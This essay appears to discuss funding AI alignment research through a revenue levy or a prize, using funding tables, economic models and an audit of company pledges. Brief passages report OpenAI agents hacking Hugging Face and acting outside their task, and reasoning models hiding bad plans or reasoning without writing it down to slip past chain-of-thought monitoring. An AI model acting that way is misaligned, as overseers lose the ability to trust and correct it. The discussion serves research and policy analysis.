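# Funding AI alignment research through a levy on AI company revenue or a large prize

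## Who pays for alignment research now, and what the two proposals would change

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when those systems are more capable than the people checking them. Its funding comes from frontier AI companies (firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose models), philanthropies and governments. Two proposals would change this. A levy would require each frontier AI company to pay a fixed share of its revenue to fund alignment research. A large prize would pay researchers only after they had produced a specified result.

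### What alignment researchers work on

Developers train an AI model by repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. They do not program its behaviour line by line, so they have to find out by experiment how it behaves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the main difficulty is generalisation. A model meets situations unlike those in its training, and nobody can be sure that what it learned will carry over. In July 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that use software to carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that the agents respected a boundary against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

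An alignment research result can work for one generation of models and fail for a later one. Chain-of-thought monitoring is an example. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Rewarding the model for steps that look good gives it an incentive to hide a bad plan. OpenAI instead rewards only the outcome, which removes the direct incentive and lets researchers read the steps for signs of trouble. When it released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from later pressure to make it look good. The method is already losing some of its value. Pachocki reports that newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing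 anything down.

### Where the problem stood in September 2026

In an essay published on September 6, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Three days later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded publicly to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon. Coxon had accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic does not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is "not clearly on track to". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

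Both statements are narrower than the headlines about them. Pachocki's is about how fast companies can safely proceed, and in the same essay he describes GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* (2026) noted. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under his forum name, evhub, he had already judged most language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about later ones. His 10% figure is a personal judgement that isn't based on any measurement.

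The two statements also don't establish that money is what the field lacks. Pachocki's proposed remedies are a slower pace, safety standards that every developer must meet, and AI systems that do alignment research.

### Who pays now

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives totals for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field): $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by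 Geoffrey Irving.

The most convenient source for the other philanthropies is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a public digest that mixes funders' own announcements with its compiler's best guesses. Figures for companies and governments are harder to source. The only ranges available for those two rows of the table are rough ones for 2025 from *Safety Spending at Scale*, an online analysis.

| Who pays | 2025 | 2026 | Standing of the figures |
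|---|---|---|---|
| Company research teams | $400–700M | no total available | Outside estimate in *Safety Spending at Scale* |
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 and its own forecast for 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | Staff member's figure for 2025; the 2026 figure is double the first half, in the *AI safety funder bulletin* |
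| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250M | Estimate in the *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | The 2026 figure is the funder's plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $20–40M | The 2026 figure is the funder's plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | The 2026 figure is an estimate |
| Governments | $100–200M | no total available | Outside estimate in *Safety Spending at Scale*; low confidence |

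The philanthropic rows add up to roughly $490 million for 2025 and $1.75 billion for 2026. Both totals are somewhat too high because funders give to and through one another, so the same dollar can appear in two rows. They are also too high as measures of alignment research in the strict sense, because Coefficient Giving's figure includes computer security and recruitment. The table leaves out company pledges to fund outside work.

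The company and government rows are less reliable than the rest. *Safety Spending at Scale* puts all philanthropic spending for 2025 at $150–250 million, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million. Its ranges also conflict with each other. It estimates total pay for safety researchers at up to $1.3 billion a year, but gives $1.25 billion as the upper limit for all safety spending, including compute. The government range includes technical standards, model testing and military work as well. These rows support only the rough conclusion that companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars and governments probably spent less.

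Much of the philanthropic money comes from one funder, Good Ventures. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts its share of Coefficient Giving's AI grants at about $1 billion for 2026. New donors may reduce Good Ventures' share, but much of their wealth would also come from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes this projection as conditional on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. The $40 billion covers every cause, and nobody has said how much of it would go to alignment research.

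### Why company spending is hard to count

Anthropic presents itself as a safety-first company but does not say what it spends on safety research. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reviewed the draft prospectus for its share listing and found no figure, though the company called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reported from the same draft that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. The missing figure would therefore reflect a trade-off inside the company.

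The nearest substitute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post in which the company began to report how it divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20. This figure covers only compute, and only for one week. Converting it to dollars would require knowing how much the compute and staff cost.

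Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls the figure conservative and concedes that compute is an imperfect gauge, because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on machines. The balance between people and machines is also shifting. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents running on Claude, Anthropic's model, worked on an open-ended safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on a common forum. Over 800 cumulative hours, and with about $18,000 of compute, they closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. One demonstration on one task is weak evidence about alignment research in general. But where such work moves from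 staff to machines, the compute share rises and payroll falls, whether or not the company is making a greater effort.

Better disclosure would not settle what counts as alignment spending. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The technique makes a model do more of what its users intend, so it fits the definition of alignment research. It also made chatbots good enough to sell. Pachocki calls it key to training early AI assistants, and he says that concrete progress on alignment has generally been closely connected to general AI progress. *Safety Spending at Scale* includes the technique in its company estimate. An accountant who treated it as ordinary product development would get a smaller number for the same company in the same year. AI companies have no standard method for separating alignment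 research from product development, so two firms could do identical work and report very different totals.

### What a levy on revenue would do

Under a levy, each AI company would pay a legally fixed percentage of its revenue, and the government would reserve the money by law for alignment research. Bills to tax AI already exist, but they would reserve the money for other purposes, and no known bill would set aside a fixed share of AI revenue for alignment research.

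Anthropic's revenue for the first six months of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reported from the public prospectus. A 1% levy, a rate chosen here only to make the arithmetic easy, would have raised $163 million from Anthropic in those six months, a little under half of what Coefficient Giving committed in all of 2025.

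The amount raised would closely track the company's sales. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was about $4.6 billion, so the same 1% levy would have raised about $46 million. A tax on profits would have raised nothing, because the company made an operating loss of $8.06 billion that year, as The Indian Express reported.

A frontier AI company now decides how much alignment research to pay for and which research to do. Under a levy, it would no longer decide the amount. Whether it still chose the research would depend on the levy's design. A public body could distribute the money, or the law could let companies spend it on their own teams, subject to some form of audit.

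### What a large prize would do

A levy raises money, and a prize pays it out. A levy could fund a prize's purse (the total sum on offer), but either could exist without the other. A philanthropist could fund the purse, and a government could spend levy proceeds entirely on grants.

Most of the philanthropic money in the table is what economists call push funding, which the funder pays before the work is done. Coefficient Giving, for instance, recently approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after the first conversation. It had to judge Tsimerman and his plan because there were no results yet. It will not get the money back if the institute produces nothing useful.

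Pull funding is money that a funder pays only for a result. Suppose a foundation trains 100 test models, plants a hidden goal in ten of them, and promises $1 million to the first team whose software picks out those ten and no others. Any team may try, but it must cover its own salaries and compute or find a backer. If nobody succeeds, the foundation keeps its $1 million and the teams are not reimbursed. A team that finds nine of the ten gets nothing, unless the rules also provide milestone awards, which are smaller payments for partial progress. The foundation does not have to guess which team is best, but it must design a test beforehand that a useless method cannot pass.

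An administrator could use the $163 million from the levy example to make sixteen grants the size of Tsimerman's, and researchers could start hiring within weeks. If the same sum were offered as a prize for a single result, it would pay for no research until somebody won, though teams might spend their own money trying.

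## Deciding whether companies should be made to pay

The case for a levy combines the claim that the world spends too little on alignment research with the claim that AI companies should supply the extra money. These claims need separate arguments, because someone can accept the first and still think that taxpayers should provide the money.

### Why companies may spend too little

A company whose AI system causes a disaster will lose customers and may face lawsuits, but most of the damage falls on other people. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the developer does not. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this example to explain why companies may have too little reason to invest in reducing harm. The same reasoning applies to catastrophes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed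 of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that a company gains from developing faster but bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

Rivals can also copy published research. If Anthropic spent $50 million finding a training method that prevents hidden goals and published it, OpenAI could use the method for far less. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that, for this reason, private investors put too little into ideas. *Position* (2025), a proposal to make AI companies release small models for outside study, applies his argument to safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs, which make it a worse investment for any single company. Anthropic could keep its method secret, but then its rivals' models would stay dangerous, and a catastrophe caused by one would hurt Anthropic too.

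Finally, each company fears falling behind. Staff and computing power that go to alignment research can't also go to the next product. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks). In the model, as the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. With enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect winning to leave them worse off. This is because, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

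Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also lead a firm to delay releasing a product so that it can learn from its rivals' mistakes. That would slow deployment, but it is another case of firms relying on others to produce safety knowledge.

### A two-firm example

Suppose that companies A and B each decide whether to spend $100 million on alignment research and publish the results. Each programme saves each company $60 million in future accidents and lawsuits, because both can use the results. A company that spends alone also loses $20 million of sales to its rival, because its next model comes out later. The table shows each company's gain or loss compared with neither spending. All the numbers are invented.

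| | B spends | B does not spend |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends** | A gains $20M, B gains $20M | A loses $60M, B gains $80M |
| **A does not spend** | A gains $80M, B loses $60M | Both get $0 |

If B spends, A makes $80 million by holding back and only $20 million by spending. If B holds back, A makes nothing by holding back and loses $60 million by spending. A is better off holding back in both cases, and so is B, so both hold back and make nothing. A law that made both of them spend would leave each $20 million better off.

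Copying is enough to produce this result, because a company that spent alone would lose $40 million even without the $20 million of lost sales. In general, suppose a programme costs *c* and saves each of *n* companies *b*. No company would fund it alone if *b* is less than *c*, but all of them would gain from a joint programme if *nb* is more than *c*.

The table leaves out benefits to the public. Suppose each programme also prevents $500 million of harm to people outside the two companies, but saves each company only $40 million. If both companies funded a programme, each would pay $100 million and save $80 million, so they would no longer want the law, even though society would gain far more than the programmes cost. Companies might therefore welcome a levy for research that helps them but oppose one for research that mainly helps everyone else.

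Treating the decision as a one-time choice also exaggerates the difficulty, because real companies can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, and when the danger is high, holding back remains a stable outcome but racing does not. Self-interest can therefore restrain companies without a law, though this gets harder when they can hide what they have built.

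This qualifies the argument for regulating speed more than the argument for a levy, because the firms in the model choose only how fast to go, and safety research comes from outside at no cost to them. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain in the model, so public funding could help companies cooperate, but even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

### What reducing the risk is worth

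Regulators compare the costs and benefits of safety rules using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. US agencies use about $10 million. At that rate, a person would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. If a research programme reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone by 1 in 100,000, it would be worth $100 to each of roughly 340 million Americans, or $34 billion in total. A programme that cost $1 billion would break even if it reduced the risk by 1 in 3.4 million.

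Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a model on this reasoning. Chad Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a representative person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. Spending more on safety means consuming less now but having a better chance of surviving to consume later. The best amount to spend satisfies

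*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of GDP (national income) spent on reducing the risk, and *δ* is the risk. Effectiveness, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With deliberately low values, Jones gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model lets effectiveness fall as spending rises. Jones solves it for one baseline set of inputs and then for 10 million random combinations.

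| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across the simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP; it is at least 1% in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%. None of these figures includes benefits to future generations. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year, which is over 150 times the roughly $1.75 billion that philanthropies expect to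 spend in 2026.

These percentages look too high given Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model appears to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If both cover ten years, the first dollar spent under the baseline assumptions buys about 41 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

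A higher estimate of the risk reverses that answer. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety. Spending is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is roughly 2.5% or more, or if early research is about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes.

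Effectiveness is the harder of the two to judge. Jones sets it by asking what spending an entire year's GDP, some $31 trillion, would achieve. A levy would raise a tiny fraction of that, and if researchers start with the most promising projects, the first few billion dollars could buy far more safety per dollar than the model assumes. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of alignment research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so Jones's model can't settle how large a levy's budget should be. The break-even figure is more useful to someone designing a levy, because it shows that a $1 billion budget would be justified if it reduced the risk by just 1 in 3.4 million.

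Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also cautions in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that the survey answers may reflect the wording of the questions and respondents' biases. Many proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI development, so it is hard to treat safety spending separately from the pace of development. Lashkari also asks whether private decisions are inefficient at all. Jones's model can't be used to answer that, because it contains no companies. Jones believes the market outcome is almost certainly inefficient, and he ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs (the chips that train AI models) to fund safety research, but he doesn't derive such a tax from the model.

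### Whether companies already buy enough alignment

A model that does what its users want is a better product, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for alignment. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, makes this case in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it lists ten other studies in which safety techniques improved performance. In one, researchers trained a small model to correct a larger model's answers, and the answers became more helpful and less harmful.

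This objection works well for faults that customers notice, but less well for a model that behaves normally in everyday use and might fail once, disastrously. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) similarly argues that whether companies leave others to produce training data that improves safety depends on how safety affects what customers buy. AE Studio itself wants government support for neglected alignment research, though it could benefit from such funding.

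Even for everyday faults, the company that trains the model may invest too little in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses an AI company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies running chatbots on it. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice damages the agency's reputation. Because the agencies compete, they generally buy more safety than would maximise their combined profits. But the AI company negotiates a fee with each agency and recovers only part of what its safety work is worth to them, so it may do too little. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks, where a company would have even less chance of recovering the value of its safety work from customers.

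Some companies may spend more on safety research than their commercial interests require. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that concern about large-scale AI risks was an important motive in founding the three leading AI companies, and that the values of their leaders and staff may lead them to do more of this research. These motives help explain why the companies in the two-firm example seem more selfish than some real ones. They also mean that the companies whose leaders care most pay for research that their rivals avoid paying for.

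Some evidence suggests that competition has improved alignment. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, describes results from Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour from a model in realistic conversations. A second model scores the conversations. Misalignment scores fell substantially during 2025 while models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved, though Rinehart makes an exception for xAI. The scores also gave engineers a target.

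The improvement is evidence against the claim that competition makes every safety measure worse. It doesn't show that companies spend enough, because nobody knows how far the scores would have fallen with more research. A company can also improve its score on the behaviours an auditor tests without fixing the ones the auditor doesn't test. Rinehart warned that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable, and three months later OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

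### Whether more money would help

Alignment may be partly or wholly unsolvable, however much is spent on it. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, accepts this possibility but still favours a large public research effort. If a serious attempt failed, governments would learn that they could not rely on alignment and would have to control AI in other ways. This is a good reason to fund some research despite the uncertainty, but not to keep increasing the budget if results never come. Even if alignment is solvable, the field might have too few good researchers to use much more money.

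Companies could also cancel some of the benefit by moving faster. Gan models three companies racing through a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at the start, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When every company in the model has to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies also raise the share used to build stronger models from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%. If the companies also agreed on a common, slower pace, it would fall to 4.1%.

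These numbers are illustrations, not predictions. The offset is probably too large, because companies in the model lose nothing by abandoning their customers, while real companies need the revenue. The risk still falls substantially, so the result supports paying for safety research, but it also suggests that a levy would reduce risk much less than a binding limit on speed would.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few competitors, giving firms more resources can reduce the danger because they spend some of the extra on safety. By the same logic, a levy could lead a company to cut its own safety team. If a company paid $100 million and cut its alignment budget by $70 million, alignment research would gain only $30 million in funding.

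### Whether liability or regulation would work better

Legal liability would deal more directly with the harm companies do to others. A company that had to compensate every victim would have a reason to prevent accidents in proportion to the harm they would cause. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and no court could award damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Liability also doesn't stop rivals from copying research, so a company that expects to pay for accidents would still prefer its competitors to discover how to prevent them.

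Compulsory insurance could solve part of this problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers making AI companies join a mutual insurer, which its customers own. The members would share the cost of accidents, so they would have a reason to fund safety research together. This resembles a levy, but the insurer could charge riskier companies more and would choose research that reduced its own claims. It would still have little reason to care about damage beyond what it could pay.

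Governments could instead require companies to meet a safety standard. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard increases safety investment, but a strict one reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the AI company out of the market. No company has yet solved alignment, so a rule requiring proof of it would also act as a ban until researchers found a way to provide that proof. Regulation and research funding therefore can't replace each other, because regulation is better at limiting danger now and research funding is better at making stricter rules possible later.

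### Companies or taxpayers

The underinvestment argument explains why voluntary spending may be too low, but not why AI companies should make up the shortfall. General taxation would solve the copying problem equally well, because a government can pay for research and give the results to everyone.

Fox proposes taxpayer funding through a government-backed Global Alignment Fund, which would draw on the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes. In March 2025, Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. If each of the 11 countries contributed 1% of its government research budget, that spending would rise almost tenfold. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to spend more than Fox's estimate for the whole world, so the multiple would be smaller today. Taxpayer funding spreads the cost widely and doesn't depend on AI companies' sales, but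 legislators would have to choose alignment over other uses of public money every year.

Other proposals would charge companies instead. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that companies agree among themselves to commit a percentage of profits to safety, so that none gains by neglecting it. Eyal and Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, would give companies tax credits for safety research, at taxpayers' expense, and fund public research with rising penalties on companies that break the rules.

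A flat levy on revenue can make companies share the cost of research, but unlike Eyal and Arbel's penalties, it wouldn't give them a reason to behave more safely, because the amount they owe doesn't depend on the danger they create. At 1%, two companies with $10 billion in sales would each pay $100 million, even if one tested its models carefully and the other didn't test them at all.

It is also unclear who would bear the cost in the end. A company could raise its prices or spend less on building stronger models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper to the racing model, Gan (2026) examines whether customers would be hurt less if the computing power for extra safety research came from them or from other research. If companies could quickly turn their research computers over to customers once development was finished, delaying that moment would hurt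 customers more than taking computing power from them now. If they couldn't, or if research already used most of the computing power, taking it from research would hurt customers less. One company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, enough in Gan's model to favour taking it from research. A revenue levy doesn't control which source a company uses.

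How much the companies should pay depends on what alignment research is for. If it is like basic science, those who benefit should pay in proportion to their benefit. In the second version of the two-firm example, two programmes save the companies $160 million and the public $1 billion, so the companies would owe about 14% of the cost. If it is more like cleaning up pollution, the companies should pay all of it, because the danger comes from products they chose to build and profit from. The pollution comparison fits better for research on the risks of frontier models, because those risks would not exist without the models. It fits less well for basic research that would also make AI more useful to hospitals, schools and governments, so the case for using taxpayers' money is stronger there.

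## Checking what voluntary commitments have delivered

A levy is harder to justify if companies will pay for enough alignment research without one. Since 2023 AI companies have promised money, computing power and shares, in amounts from a few million dollars to tens of billions. Five questions help to judge what such a promise is worth:

1. What quantity has the company promised?
2. If the promise is a percentage, what is it a percentage of?
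3. When must the company deliver?
4. Who checks that it has delivered?
5. What happens if it hasn't?

The base of a percentage can matter as much as the percentage itself. Suppose OpenAI promised 1% of its 2026 revenue without specifying how that revenue would be measured. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. That implies about $35 billion for 2026, 1% of which is $350 million. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put OpenAI's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, at about $50 billion at the end of November, 1% of which is $500 million. OpenAI could pay the smaller sum and still claim to have kept its promise.

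Dates also matter, because a promise of $25 billion means $5 billion a year if spent over five years but $1 billion a year over 25. Grants are easy to verify, since the recipient can confirm that the money arrived, but only the company can see how it divides its computing power. A company that loses nothing by breaking a promise has little reason to keep it when money is short.

### OpenAI's 20% of compute

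In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. They said it had to compete for computing power in OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one person said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond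 to Kahn, but their account agrees with Leike's public statement after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. According to one of the six, it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI later told US senators that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not one team, and that it was still keeping that promise. In the original announcement, OpenAI did expect other teams to contribute. But it is not known to have published accounts that would let an outsider check. The four years run until July 2027, so on the most generous reading the company still has time.

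The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As a made-up example, suppose it had secured 100,000 chips by then and set aside 20,000 for safety. If it had a million chips three years later, the same 20,000 would be 2% of the total. A company can therefore keep a promise of 20% while the share of its computing power that goes to safety shrinks every year.

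### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a smaller but more definite commitment, a fund of just over $10 million for independent researchers, set up through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* also lists four philanthropic donors, so the companies did not provide all the money. The Forum doesn't say how much each donor gave, though AllMind AI's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring* reports $1 million from OpenAI's nonprofit.

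The fund opened its first round in April 2024, and in the second it gave more than $5 million for projects by 11 of over 100 applicants, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund asked for second-round proposals in late 2024, but the Forum did not announce the winners until December 2025.

Judging by their titles, only about three of the 11 projects concern alignment. Apollo Research is building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, the Institute for Decentralized AI is studying how to oversee networks of agents, and the University of Toronto is studying how sanctions regulate groups of language models. Most of the others test whether AI could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks. That work is useful, but it addresses misuse by people more than models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

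Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* also restricts funding to projects on models that companies have already deployed. Grantees can't use the money to look for problems in a model before its release, when finding them would be most useful.

The fund has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it at first, with an advisory committee that included company representatives, as Mobile World Live reported at the launch. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' association, took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects but has not described any new contributions.

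### Calls for a fixed share of resources

In a 2023 paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. No company is known to have adopted this target. The nearest published figure, Anthropic's 6% of research compute, is less than a fifth of the target. The comparison is loose because the target applies to budgets rather than compute and includes ethical use.

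One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require a company to devote minimum shares of its compute to certain uses, for example at least 70% to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety work that others can examine. If both percentages apply to the company's total compute, at most 5% remains for everything else, including building stronger models. The rule would therefore limit the pace of AI development as much as it would fund safety.

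A 25% target would be much easier to meet if it covered only research compute rather than all compute. If a company used half its compute to serve customers and half for research, a quarter of its total compute would be half of its research compute. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research and development, so for such a company it would be 3% of the total.

A November 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong would have companies commit 25% of their compute to safety when their models reach a set level of capability. Tying the commitment to capability means that nobody has to guess when dangerous models will arrive, and the deadline comes sooner if progress speeds up. But somebody has to measure the capability, and a company could delay the test or dispute the score. A company that waited for the trigger would also start the extra research late, and some alignment problems may take years to solve.

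### OpenAI's newer pledges

On February 19, 2026 (Business Today, 2026), OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the grant was worth about £5.6 million and brought the fund to more than £27 million, so OpenAI supplied roughly a fifth. The money goes entirely to alignment research, and OpenAI does not control which projects the fund selects.

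The grant is also probably additional, meaning that it pays for research that would not otherwise happen. The institute had already reviewed a large pool of proposals, and typical projects cost between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI's contribution could therefore pay for between five large projects and about a hundred small ones that had passed review but would otherwise have gone unfunded. It would have added less if another donor had been ready to fund the same projects.

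The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, has made a much larger commitment. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on "AI resilience", meaning efforts to reduce AI's risks while increasing its benefits. The foundation set no timetable, as WTOP noted, and did not divide the money between the two areas. It has since split AI resilience into four parts: biological threats, cybersecurity, effects on young people, and the safety of AI models. According to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, even the last includes independent testing and industry standards as well as research.

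Nobody outside the foundation can say how much of the $25 billion will reach alignment researchers. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the programme, reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but he gave no figure for model safety. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome for society depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now regards it as one part of a larger problem. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the foundation will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, but this is an outsider's guess.

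The OpenAI Foundation has at least begun to spend far more than before. OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, and about $41 million in 2025, according to its tax filing, as reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In early 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The foundation appears to be meeting its only dated target early, though that target includes no commitment to alignment.

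### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. Anthropic was worth close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, according to Boston 25 News. At that valuation, the shares would be worth about $50 billion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline.

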